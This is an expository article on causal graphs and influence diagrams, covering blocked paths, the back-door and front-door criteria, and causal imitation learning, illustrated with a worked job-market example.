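# Back-door and front-door paths from a decision to a utility: how blocking tests show whether a choice can matter

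## Causal graphs, blocked paths and decision nodes

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. Geneticists and social scientists have drawn such diagrams since the early twentieth century. In *Causal Diagrams*, Greenland and Pearl (2017) date the modern use to the 1980s, when researchers began to read the diagrams as probability models, and the 1990s, when they began to use them to predict the effects of interventions. Meanwhile, decision analysts had been drawing very similar diagrams with two extra kinds of node, one for choices and one for payoffs.

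Joining the two traditions lets an analyst follow the arrows from a choice to a payoff and find out whether the choice can affect it. Much of the answer depends only on which way the arrows point, so the analyst can often find it before assigning any numbers.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use a job market with two players. An applicant is either hard-working or lazy, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant decides whether to go to university. The employer sees the education but not the temperament, and decides whether to hire. Write T for the temperament, D1 for the applicant's choice, D2 for the employer's choice, and U1 and U2 for the payoffs of applicant and employer. The graph has seven arrows:

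T→D1, T→U1, T→U2, D1→D2, D1→U1, D2→U1, D2→U2

The arrows T→U1 and D1→U1 are there because going to university lowers the applicant's utility, and lowers it more for a lazy applicant. The absent arrows matter too, and Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) point to two of them in an earlier version of the same game in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. There is no arrow from T to D2, because the employer cannot observe temperament, and none from D1 to U2, because the employer does not care about a degree for its own sake.

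A node at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the node at its head. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows, so D2, U1 and U2 are descendants of D1, but T is not. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, which makes this a directed acyclic graph. Greenland and Pearl also require a causal graph to contain every common cause of the variables in it. If family wealth affected both university and hiring, and the graph left wealth out, the tests below could give wrong results.

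### When a path carries dependence

A path is a sequence of distinct nodes, each joined to the next by an arrow. The arrows may point either way, so D1←T→U2 is a path. On a directed path, every arrow points the same way, so the path runs from cause to effect.

Each node inside a path forms one of three kinds of junction. One is a **chain**, such as T→D1→D2, where T is an applicant's temperament, D1 is whether they go to university, and D2 is the employer's hiring decision. Knowing the middle node blocks the chain. Temperament helps an outsider predict the hiring decision, but it adds nothing once the outsider knows whether the applicant went to university, because the employer acts on education alone.

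A **fork**, such as D1←T→U2, is also open unless T is known, but its two ends are correlated because they share a cause. If hard workers go to university more often and are also worth more to an employer, this path makes education and the employer's payoff correlated without either causing the other.

A **collider** is a node where two arrows on a path meet head to head, as in T→U2←D2. It blocks the path until someone learns its value or the value of any of its descendants.

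Most people find this last rule odd at first, and a small example from Greenland and Pearl helps. Let A and B be independent variables that each take the value 0 or 1, and let C = A + B. Suppose A and B are fair coin flips. The probability that A = 1 is then 1/2 whatever the value of B. But once we know that C = 1, A must be 0 if B is 1, and 1 if B is 0. Knowing the sum lets us infer the result of one flip from the other, even though neither flip affects the other.

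A vaguer announcement has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the listener hears only that C is not zero, a fact downstream of C. Three combinations of A and B remain possible, and the probability that A = 1 is 1/2 if B is 1 but 1 if B is 0. This is why the rule for colliders has to include descendants.

Here is the full definition. A set S of known variables blocks a path if at least one of these holds somewhere on it:

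- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle node is in S;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

The set S blocks a path if the path contains at least one such junction, and otherwise the path is open. S **d-separates** two variables if it blocks every path between them.

In the job market example, D1 d-separates T from D2. Conditioning on D1 blocks the chain T→D1→D2, and a collider at U1 or U2 blocks every other path between T and D2. Hammond and colleagues conclude that, for someone who already knows an applicant went to university, learning that the employer hired the applicant does not change the probability that the applicant is hard-working.

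A d-separation test can rule out dependence between two variables but can't establish it. As Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, if S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S whatever probabilities are attached to the graph. If S leaves a path open, some probabilities would make the two dependent given S, but the actual ones may not. For example, Greenland and Pearl point out that two open paths can carry opposite influences that cancel.

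### Setting a variable and observing it

An employer may learn something about a person from their degree. If a ministry sent everyone to university, the employer could no longer learn this from a degree. Greenland and Pearl note that scientists use the word "control" for both setting a variable and sorting cases by its value. A separate notation distinguishes the two. Setting a variable D to the value d from outside is an intervention, written do(D = d). In the graph, it deletes every arrow into D and leaves the others unchanged.

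The algebra is just as short. In the job market the probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor for each node:

P(t) · P(d1 | t) · P(d2 | d1) · P(u1 | t, d1, d2) · P(u2 | t, d2)

Under do(D1 = university), the second factor drops out and "university" replaces d1 in the remaining factors. The distribution of temperament stays at P(t) because the ministry did not look at temperament. An observer who only sees that an applicant went to university must keep the second factor and revise P(t) to P(t | university).

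The intervention also removes some paths, because it deletes the arrows into D1. Every remaining path from D1 starts with an arrow pointing out of it. If the rest of the arrows also point forward, the path is directed. Otherwise, two arrows on the path point into the same node, called a collider, which blocks the path when nothing else is known. Only directed paths can therefore carry the effect of an intervention.

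### Choices and payoffs as nodes

The product above contains the factor P(d1 | t), the probability that an applicant of a given temperament goes to university. The applicant sets this probability rather than nature, and influence diagrams distinguish the two cases. An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node. A **chance node**, such as T, has a probability table. A **utility node** has an agent's payoff as its value. A **decision node** is a variable whose value an agent chooses, and it has no probability table. An arrow into a decision node is an **information link**, which shows what the agent observes before choosing.

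Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the notation to several agents by assigning each decision and utility node to one agent, which gives a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID). In the job market, D1 and U1 belong to the applicant, and D2 and U2 belong to the employer.

A **decision rule** fills the gap at a decision node by giving a probability for each action after each possible observation. The applicant's rule has one line for hard-working and one for lazy, while the employer's has one for applicants with a degree and one for those without. An agent's strategy is the set of its decision rules, and here each player has only one. Koller and Milch observe that a decision rule has the same form as a probability table. Putting a rule at every decision node therefore turns the MAID into an ordinary Bayesian network, a directed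 acyclic graph with a probability table at each node. Everything above about blocked paths then applies, as does the usual arithmetic for expected payoffs.

An information link lets an agent use an observation but does not require the agent to. An applicant whose rule is "go to university whatever my temperament" has the link T→D1 but does not use it.

In Hammond and colleagues' game, the applicant gets a payoff of 5 for a job offer and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The employer gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, loses 2 for hiring a lazy one, loses 1 for rejecting a hard worker, and gets 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Half of all applicants are hard-working.

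Agents are usually assumed to choose rules that form a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. A game may have several equilibria, and this one has three kinds.

In the most instructive of the three, lazy applicants never go to university and hard-working ones go half the time. The employer hires everyone with a degree and four-fifths of those without. Neither side can gain by changing strategy. A hard worker expects 5 − 1 = 4 from university and 4/5 × 5 = 4 from staying away, so has no reason to prefer either. A lazy applicant expects 3 from university and 4 without it, so stays away. One in three applicants without a degree is hard-working, so the employer expects to lose 1/3 whether it hires or rejects one. Applicants with a degree are all hard-working, so the employer hires them.

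### The paths from university to the two payoffs

In *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2012) classify paths in a MAID partly by the direction of the first arrow, which determines what can happen along the path under an intervention. A **back-door path** from D1 starts with an arrow pointing into D1, and a **front-door path** starts with an arrow pointing out of it. A front-door path that is not directed is an **indirect front-door path**, and it must contain a collider, by the argument given for interventions. (Pearl's front-door criterion has a similar name but is a different thing, a method of estimation.) The job market has eleven paths from D1 to a utility node.

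| Path from D1 | Kind | With nothing else known |
|---|---|---|
| D1→U1 | directed | open |
| D1→D2→U1 | directed | open |
| D1←T→U1 | back-door | open |
| D1←T→U2←D2→U1 | back-door | blocked at U2 |
| D1→D2→U2←T→U1 | indirect front-door | blocked at U2 |
| D1→D2→U2 | directed | open |
| D1←T→U2 | back-door | open |
| D1←T→U1←D2→U2 | back-door | blocked at U1 |
| D1→U1←T→U2 | indirect front-door | blocked at U1 |
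| D1→U1←D2→U2 | indirect front-door | blocked at U1 |
| D1→D2→U1←T→U2 | indirect front-door | blocked at U1 |

Every collider in the table is a utility node. Koller and Milch do not allow arrows out of utility nodes, so no player can observe a payoff before choosing, and neither player's observations can open these six paths. An analyst who later studies the files can open them by accident. If the analyst selects only the cases in which the employer's payoff was negative, every applicant who was hired is lazy and every applicant who was rejected is hard-working, because the employer's payoff is negative only after hiring a lazy applicant or rejecting a hard-working one. This is the same effect as in the coin example.

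### Two questions about the same arrow

To see whether the choice at D1 can change a payoff, the analyst looks for directed paths from D1 to the utility nodes. There are two to U1 and one to U2, so the choice about university may matter to both players.

Whether the choice does matter depends on the numbers and on the rules in use. In the equilibrium just described, going to university lowers a hard-working applicant's utility by 1 along D1→U1. Along D1→D2→U1, it raises the chance of a job from 4/5 to 1, which adds 5 × 1/5 = 1 to expected utility. The two effects cancel, so the choice makes no difference to this applicant. A lazy applicant would lose 2 along the first path and gain the same 1 along the second, for a net loss of 1. If the employer hired graduates and non-graduates at the same rate, going to university would have no effect through D2, so the applicant needs to know the employer's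 rule to choose well. Koller and Milch use the term "strategic relevance" for cases where the best rule at one decision can depend on the rule in use at another.

The other question is whether someone can work out the size of the change from records of past choices. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) uses diagrams to decide whether an analyst's assumptions are enough to identify a causal effect from nonexperimental data. Suppose the players have followed this equilibrium for years, and an analyst has a file of applicants' educations and payoffs, but not their temperaments. The average payoff was 4 both for applicants who went to university and for those who did not, so from the file, university appears to make no difference on average.

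Suppose the ministry sends everyone to university while the employer keeps its old rule. Every applicant gets the job. The hard-working half end with 4 and the lazy half with 3, for an average of 3.5. If the ministry had kept everyone away, the average would have been 4. University therefore lowers the average payoff by half a point, but the difference in the file is zero. The gap comes from the open back-door path D1←T→U1. The graduates in the file were all hard-working, so their payoffs don't show how much university lowers the payoff for the lazy.

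With other payoffs or habits, the error could run in the opposite direction, and the analyst could not tell from the recorded data. The causal graph can help. Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether the recorded variables suffice to block paths like this one, and the front-door criterion can sometimes be used to recover an effect from a variable that lies between the choice and the payoff. If no directed path leads from the choice to the payoff, the effect is zero, and the analyst needs neither criterion nor the data to establish this.

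## The back-door criterion when the variable is a decision

Pearl's back-door criterion picks out variables that let an analyst remove the association created by open back-door paths. For a decision D and an outcome Y, a set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if

- no member of Z is a descendant of D, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from D to Y.

An analyst who has recorded such a set can work out the effect of setting D from ordinary records, using the **adjustment formula**:

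P(y | do(d)) = Σz P(y | d, z) · P(z)

The symbol Σz means a sum over every combination of values z that the set can take. The analyst sorts past cases into groups with the same z, finds how often y followed d in each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the population. Plain conditioning on d differs only in weighting each group by its share of the people who chose d.

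### University and performance at work

To apply the formula to the job market, suppose the employer hires everyone for a trial period, and add a node Y for whether a worker performs well. Half of all applicants are hard-working and half are lazy. 80% of the hard-working applicants and 20% of the lazy ones go to university. A hard worker performs well with probability 0.9 and a lazy one with probability 0.3, whether or not they went to university.

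Out of 1,000 applicants, then, 400 hard-working ones and 100 lazy ones go to university. Four in five graduates are hard-working, but only one in five of the others. The shares who perform well are:

- graduates: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- non-graduates: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Temperament (T) satisfies the back-door criterion because it is not a descendant of D1 and it blocks D1←T→Y, the only open back-door path. Adjusting for it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 if a ministry sends everyone to university, and the same 0.60 if it sends no one. No directed path leads from D1 to Y, so the effect had to be zero, and the whole gap of 0.36 comes from the back-door path.

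The analyst can also reach 0.60 by inverse probability weighting, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. This method weights each record by 1 divided by the probability that someone with that person's temperament makes the choice they made. A hard-working graduate counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a lazy graduate 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 400 hard-working graduates then count as 500 people, and so do the 100 lazy ones. The reweighted graduates have the same mix of temperaments as the population, and 60% of them perform well.

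### Why an agent's own inputs are enough

An analyst often has to decide what to record before knowing the whole graph. When the variable is a decision, the analyst can record its parents, which are the things the agent observed before choosing, because they always satisfy the back-door criterion.

The proof is short. No parent of D can also be a descendant of D, because the arrows would then form a loop. This settles the first condition. For the second, take any back-door path from D to Y. Its first arrow points into D, so the next node along the path is a parent of D. The arrow between them points away from that parent, so two arrows cannot meet head to head there. The parent is therefore the middle of a chain or a fork, and knowing it blocks the path. It makes no difference what lies further along. (The argument assumes that Y is not itself a parent of D, which holds for any payoff that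 arrives after the choice.)

The product formula from the previous section leads to the same place. An intervention drops the decision's own factor, which Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, writes as a division. For every outcome in which D = d,

P(all variables | do(d)) = P(all variables) / P(d | parents of D)

Summing over everything except Y turns this into the adjustment formula, with the parents of D as the set Z.

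An applicant who knows their own temperament does not need to average over temperaments. They can look up how past applicants of the same temperament fared after each choice and pick the choice with the higher average payoff. More generally, an agent whose inputs are all in the graph can treat its own action as one more observation and still get the right expected utility, because E[U | do(d), parents] equals E[U | d, parents].

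The division above is undefined if P(d | parents) is zero, so every action must have positive probability after every observation. Bareinboim and colleagues call this assumption positivity. The equilibrium in the previous section violates positivity because lazy applicants never go to university. More generally, agents who always take their best action produce no data on the alternatives.

Anyone with the complete influence diagram can avoid the problem, because its probability and payoff tables also cover actions that nobody takes. They can assign D any decision rule that gives every action a nonzero probability, then condition on D and its parents. The probabilities they choose don't matter, since P(d | parents) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of P(y | d, parents) and cancels.

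### When an input went unrecorded

If the file leaves out temperament, as it did in the previous section, an analyst who conditions on education alone will expect 78% of workers to perform well once everyone goes to university, but the true figure is 60%. Adding more workers to the file would not help, because the mistake is in the weights.

Pearl traces the failure to the formula above. If a parent of the decision is missing from the records, the analyst cannot estimate P(d | parents) and may have no way to recover the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which a hidden cause influences both an action and its reward. Conditioning on the action gives an expected reward of 0, while the true value is 0.4. They add that the same thing could happen with health records. If physicians tend to prescribe a new drug to patients with access to better care, the drug will look more effective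 than it is.

An analyst can sometimes estimate a decision's effect even when one of the decision's parents is unmeasured. In one of Pearl's examples, the season affects both whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains, and either the sprinkler or rain can make the pavement wet. An analyst with records of rain can estimate the sprinkler's effect on the pavement without knowing the season, because rain blocks the back-door path sprinkler←season→rain→pavement and does not descend from the sprinkler. In other cases, a variable between the choice and the outcome can help, through the front-door formula in the next section. The harder cases include those in which an agent's choice depends on an inclination that even the agent does not observe.

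### Two decisions in a row

With several decisions, an early choice can change the information behind a later one. In *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, Pearl and Robins (2013, first published in 1995) describe doctors treating AIDS patients with bactrim, a drug that prevents a common infection. The doctors choose a dose, see whether the patient develops the infection, and then choose a second dose. The infection is a sign of the patient's immune status, which also affects survival, so an analyst has to adjust for the infection to judge the second dose. But the infection is also a consequence of the first dose, and adjusting for a consequence of a treatment distorts the estimate of its effect.

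Pearl and Robins resolve the conflict by giving each decision its own set of variables. Number the decisions in order. The set Zk for decision k must meet two conditions:

- no member of Zk is a descendant of decision k;
- Zk, together with the earlier decisions and their sets, blocks every back-door path from decision k to Y in the graph without the arrows into later decisions.

The arrows into later decisions drop out because the plan fixes those decisions in advance. If the sets pass, the effect of a plan with two decisions, a and then b, is

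P(y | do(a), do(b)) = Σ P(y | a, b, z1, z2) · P(z1) · P(z2 | z1, a)

where the sum runs over all values of z1 and z2. With only one decision, this **sequential back-door criterion** is the ordinary one.

A bad choice of set for an early decision can leave no suitable set for a later one. Pearl and Robins prove that this never happens if the analyst always picks a minimal set, one that is no longer suitable if any member is removed. The analyst can therefore go through the decisions in order, and if the search fails at any of them, no other choice of sets would have succeeded. It may still be possible to determine the effect after such a failure, because other methods can evaluate some plans that this criterion rejects.

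Adding a second stage to the job market example shows the difference. Suppose a lottery determines who goes to university. The employer hires everyone, gives each worker a test, R, and then decides whether to assign a mentor, M. A mentor raises any worker's chance of performing well by 0.1. University helps with the test but still has no effect on performance. Hard-working graduates always pass, lazy graduates and hard workers without a degree pass half the time, and lazy workers without a degree never pass. The file contains education, test results, mentoring and performance, but not temperament.

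| Education | Test | Share of that education group | Hard-working | Perform well without a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Pass | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.7 |
| University | Fail | 1/4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| No university | Pass | 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| No university | Fail | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the employer has been giving mentors to 80% of the workers who failed the test and 20% of those who passed. If the analyst ignores the test, mentoring looks harmful, because 57% of graduates with a mentor perform well, against 67% of those without. The back-door path M←R←T→Y is open, and most graduates with mentors are lazy.

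Adjusting for the test result throughout biases the estimated effect of university, because the test result is a collider on D1→R←T→Y and holding it fixed opens the path. Anyone who passed without a degree must be hard-working, whereas someone who passed with a degree may be lazy. Half of all workers pass, so the analyst gives the pass and fail groups equal weight. For workers without a mentor, this gives (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 for graduates and (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 for non-graduates. University therefore appears to reduce performance by 0.2, although it has no effect.

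The sequential criterion assigns the empty set to D1 and the set {R} to M. The formula then weights the test results separately for each education group. Without mentors, it gives 3/4 × 0.7 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.6 for graduates and 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the others. With mentors for everyone, both figures rise to 0.7.

### Rules that respond to observations

A real employer would be more likely to adopt a decision rule such as "assign a mentor to everyone who fails". To evaluate a rule, the analyst puts the rule's own probabilities in place of those that the past decision-makers followed. If π(m | r) is the probability that the new rule chooses m after test result r, then

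P(y | do(d1), do(π)) = Σ P(y | d1, r, m) · π(m | r) · P(r | d1)

where the sum runs over r and m. Under the rule of mentoring everyone who fails, 62.5% of graduates perform well, compared with 67.5% of the others. University now lowers performance slightly, because graduates fail less often and so get fewer mentors. The effect runs along D1→R→M→Y. A plan that fixed the mentoring decision in advance would cut out this path by removing the arrow R→M.

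The path test has to allow for the arrows that a new rule adds from its inputs to decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore check each decision in a graph where later decisions have these arrows. This test is harder to pass than the one for fixed actions, since the added arrows can open paths. Recorded parents are still enough, because every rule based on recorded history passes if each past decision depended only on that history and independent chance.

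*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, with that assumption and positivity, the sequential adjustment formula leads to the same backward induction used in reinforcement learning, which trains agents to choose actions that lead to high long-run reward. Backward induction starts with the last decision and works back to the first.

### Copying an expert who saw more

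All of these methods need a record of the outcome. Imitation learning aims to train a system to perform as well as an expert, using a record of the expert's actions but not of the resulting payoffs.

Suppose a recruiter interviews all applicants and hires exactly the hard-working ones. The firm wants to automate the job, but its file contains only education and the hiring decision. If the university rates are 80% and 20% as before, the file shows that the recruiter hired 80% of graduates and 20% of the others. A program that copies these proportions cannot identify which graduates to hire. With the employer's payoffs from the previous section, the recruiter earns an average of 1.5 per applicant and the program earns 0.54. Hiring all graduates and nobody else would earn 0.9, but the firm could not learn this from its file, which doesn't record payoffs.

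The trouble is again a back-door path, D2←T→U2, since the recruiter's decision depended on temperament. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, first published in 2020, turn the back-door criterion into a test for when copying works. Look for a set Z, among the observations available to the imitator, that blocks every back-door path from the action to the payoff. If one exists, the imitator should choose each action with the probability P(d | z) found in the expert's records. Its payoffs then have the distribution

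Σ P(y | d, z) · P(d | z) · P(z) = P(y)

with the sum over d and z. This is the expert's own distribution. The equation holds whatever P(y | d, z) may be, which is why nobody needs to have recorded the payoff. Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee that any imitator will match the expert, although the actual probabilities in the records sometimes make it possible.

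Drone recordings of highway traffic illustrate the problem. A human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone overhead cannot see the light. In a simplified model of this case, the driver always gets a reward of 1, while an imitator that exactly copies the driver's recorded behaviour gets 0.5 on average.

Extra observations can make an imitator worse. In another version of the driving example, the tail light affects the reward only through the driver's action, and the records include the braking of a car in the next lane. Weather affects both that braking and the reward, so the braking is a collider on the path action←tail light→braking←weather→reward. Zhang and colleagues trained one imitator that observed the neighboring car's braking and one that did not. The distance between the imitator's distribution of rewards and the expert's was 0.29 with the observation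 and 0.002 without it.

When an expert takes several actions, the criterion of Pearl and Robins is no longer strict enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a counterexample with two fair coins, U1 and U2, each worth 0 or 1. The expert sees U1 and sets the first action equal to it. The expert then sees a signal that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and sets the second action equal to the signal. The reward is 1 if the first action, the second action and U2 add up to an even number. The expert always gets this reward. An imitator who sees the signal but not U1 gets it half the time, whatever it does.

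The Pearl–Robins test misses this because it removes the arrow from the signal to the second action. The signal is then a collider between the two coins, which blocks the back-door path from the first action. But the imitator's second action responds to the signal, so the path first action←U1→signal→second action→reward is open. Kumor and colleagues therefore test each action in a graph where later actions have the imitator's inputs, much as Bareinboim and colleagues do for responsive rules. They exempt an action if it can no longer affect the reward once the imitator has taken over the later ones. Their criterion is necessary and sufficient when the imitator knows only the graph.

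In a task with a thousand steps, the sets become unwieldy because they can include more and more of the history. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) keep only a sliding window of recent steps. They prove that this window still satisfies the sequential imitation criterion if the causal structure is the same at every step and no influence, hidden or recorded, reaches back further than the window.

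Tagor and colleagues tested their two new methods on simulated robots in mazes. In one task, an ant-like robot has to reach a goal in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass is a collider, with arrows from both the wind and the robot's orientation. Four standard imitation methods used the compass and never reached the goal. The two new methods did not use it and succeeded in 91% and 84% of runs in a medium-sized maze, compared with 88% for the expert. In a large maze, they succeeded in 45% and 59% of runs, compared with 56% for the expert.

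As long as the wind behaved as it had during the expert's demonstrations, the standard methods, which used the compass, scored about as well as versions that ignored it. Their scores fell sharply only when the wind changed, so testing them in the original conditions would not have exposed the fault. The theorem did not guarantee the new methods' success, because the robot's hidden orientation affects the expert's actions and the imitator's observations do not fully make up for it. The method also requires a correct causal graph, which was available here because Tagor and colleagues had specified each simulation's causal model themselves.

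Other researchers use instrumental variables when hidden causes remain. An instrument is a recorded variable that shifts a suspected cause but is unrelated to the hidden noise that disturbs the effect. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert can see from noise that neither expert nor imitator can see, and uses earlier parts of the recorded trajectories as instruments. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that the imitator can run to check whether a candidate instrument is valid before learning from it.

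## Front-door paths and the front-door criterion

An instrument shifts the choice from upstream. When a cause of the choice is missing from the data, an analyst can sometimes instead use a variable that lies between the choice and the outcome. Pearl's front-door criterion tests whether this will work. The name is easy to misread in work on games, where a front-door path is any path that leaves the decision by an outgoing arrow.

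Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, matched patterns of paths in a MAID to the reasons an agent can have for caring about a decision. Antos and Pfeffer wrote an algorithm that searches a game for those patterns. Everitt and colleagues use "frontdoor" more narrowly, for a directed path from a decision to a utility node.

Finding front-door paths requires only the graph, whereas Pearl's front-door criterion is for estimating an effect from records when the analyst cannot block the back-door paths. A front-door path can exist where the criterion fails. In the job market, D1→U1 and D1→D2→U1 both lead from university to the applicant's payoff. Hiring lies on only the second path, and university directly lowers the applicant's payoff whether or not a job follows, so an analyst cannot recover the whole effect from records of hiring. The analyst has a better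 chance of recovering the effect on the employer's payoff, because the only directed path to it from university runs through hiring.

### Two back-door steps

Call the choice X, the outcome Y, and the variable or set of variables between them M, the mediator. Pearl requires that

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y;
- no back-door path from X to M is open;
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

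If all three hold, the effect of setting X follows from the **front-door formula**:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) · Σx′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′)

Here x is the value the analyst wants to test, while x′ runs over every value that people in the records chose.

The formula comes from using the back-door criterion twice. The first use gives the effect of X on M. No back-door path from X to M is open, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for anything, and P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).

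Next take the effect of M on Y. The hidden cause that makes the criterion necessary creates a back-door path here, running from M back to X, from X to the hidden cause, and on to Y. But X blocks that path and is not a descendant of M, so it satisfies the back-door criterion for M and Y. The adjustment formula then gives

P(y | do(m)) = Σx′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′)

It remains to join the two effects:

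P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | do(x)) · P(y | do(m))

This last step needs an argument because an analyst who sets X only observes M. Ordinary probability gives P(y | m, do(x)) as the second factor. When X is set from outside, no open back-door path connects M to Y, so observing m and setting m give the same distribution for Y. When M is also set, X can no longer affect Y, because every directed path from X to Y goes through M. So P(y | m, do(x)) equals P(y | do(m)), and substituting the two earlier results gives the front-door formula.

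Pearl remarks that most of the statistical literature warned researchers never to adjust for something the treatment affects. The doctors' dilemma in the previous section shows why. The front-door formula does use a consequence of the treatment, M, but in two separate stages. A single adjustment for M would give the wrong answer.

### A hiring file without temperaments

Suppose the employer gives up the trial period and hires graduates with probability 0.9 and other applicants with probability 0.1. As before, hired workers perform well with probability 0.9 if they are hard-working and 0.3 if they are lazy. An unfilled post still turns out well for the employer half the time. Let Y now stand for a good outcome for the employer. The file records education, hiring and outcomes, but not temperament.

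Half of all applicants go to university, and as in the previous section, 78% of graduates perform well once hired, against 42% of the others. The raw comparison is

- graduates: 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.752
- non-graduates: 0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.492

University appears to raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.26. Some of that gap comes from the unrecorded temperaments, through D1←T→Y.

However, hiring meets Pearl's conditions. The only directed path from university to the outcome is D1→D2→Y, which passes through hiring. The only back-door path from university to hiring is D1←T→Y←D2, which the collider at Y blocks. The only back-door path from hiring to the outcome is D2←D1←T→Y, which D1 blocks.

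For a hired applicant, the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.60. For an unfilled post it is 0.5. The formula then gives

- everyone goes to university: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59
- no one goes: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51

The true effect is 0.08, less than a third of the raw gap. Adjusting for temperament in the previous section gave the same 0.60. Here the analyst gets it without knowing anyone's temperament, because graduates and non-graduates, weighted by their shares of the population, together have the population's mix of hard-working and lazy people.

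When the mediator has only two values, the effect is also a product. University raises the chance of being hired by 0.8 and hiring raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1, so the effect is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Comparing all filled posts with all unfilled ones overestimates the second factor, because nine in ten hired workers are graduates. Filled posts turn out well 74.4% of the time, so hiring seems to add 0.244. The product then rises to 0.195, which brings back most of the bias.

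This analysis holds the employer's hiring rule fixed. An employer who knew that a ministry had sent everyone to university might well change the rule.

A raw comparison can even have the wrong sign. Pearl's standard example is smoking and lung cancer, where tar in the lungs is the mediator and the hidden cause is a gene that might produce both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, works through the example with invented figures in which half the people smoke. About 15% of smokers get cancer, against 90% of non-smokers, so smoking appears to protect against cancer. But tar raises the risk in both groups, from 10% to 15% among smokers and from 90% to 95% among non-smokers, and 95% of smokers have tar deposits, compared with 5% of non-smokers. The front-door formula gives a cancer risk of 54.75% if everyone smokes and 50.25% if no one does.

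### An employer who knows more than the file

Suppose the employer also learns each applicant's temperament privately, perhaps from a former teacher. This adds an arrow T→D2 to the graph and opens D2←T→Y, a back-door path from hiring to the outcome that knowing D1 does not block, so the third condition fails. The second condition also fails, because D1←T→D2 is an open back-door path from university to hiring.

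The error can be large. If an employer ignores degrees and hires 90% of hard-working applicants and 10% of lazy ones, university has no effect, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.67 whether everyone goes or no one does. In the file, the employer hires 74% of graduates and 26% of non-graduates. Hired graduates perform well 88% of the time, and hired non-graduates 72%. An analyst who puts these figures into the front-door formula gets 0.72 with university and 0.58 without, an effect of 0.14 when the true effect is zero.

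Pearl shows that no formula can determine a choice's effect on an outcome from the records if an unrecorded cause influences both the choice and one of its direct consequences on the way to the outcome. Temperament is now such a cause, because it influences both the choice about university and hiring.

The analyst also can't detect the problem by studying the file, because any table of education, hiring and outcomes could have come from a graph with a suitable hidden cause that meets the three conditions. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) cites a proof by Bhattacharya and Nabi that the conditions can be tested under mild further assumptions. Without those assumptions, the analyst has to find out what the employer knew, for instance by asking the people who did the hiring.

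### When some combinations never occur

The 0.42 in the calculation above came from the few non-graduates who got jobs. If the employer never hired a non-graduate, the file would contain no cases from which to calculate that number, so the inner sum would be missing a term.

The analyst could still estimate the effect on those who chose to go. Graduates have a good outcome with probability 0.752. Without a degree, none of them would have been hired and the probability would have been 0.5, so university raised it by 0.252. The true effect for the whole population would be only 0.09, because most of the people who chose university are hard-working, and hiring hard-working people pays off more.

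Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, call the missing condition full support, meaning that every value of the choice must occur alongside every value of the mediator. They show that when it fails on one side, the method estimates the average effect on the people who made the choice, or on those who did not, instead of on everyone. In the job market, an analyst who overlooked this would estimate nearly three times the effect a ministry could achieve.

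### How often the conditions hold

Researchers have rarely used the front-door formula on real data, mostly because they doubt that its conditions hold. The mediator has to carry the entire effect of the choice, and nothing hidden can influence both the mediator and the outcome. Few variables plausibly meet both conditions. According to Bellemare and colleagues, the economist Guido Imbens and others dispute even the smoking example, because smoking may cause cancer by routes other than tar, which would break the first condition, and a hazardous workplace may cause both tar deposits and cancer, which would break the third.

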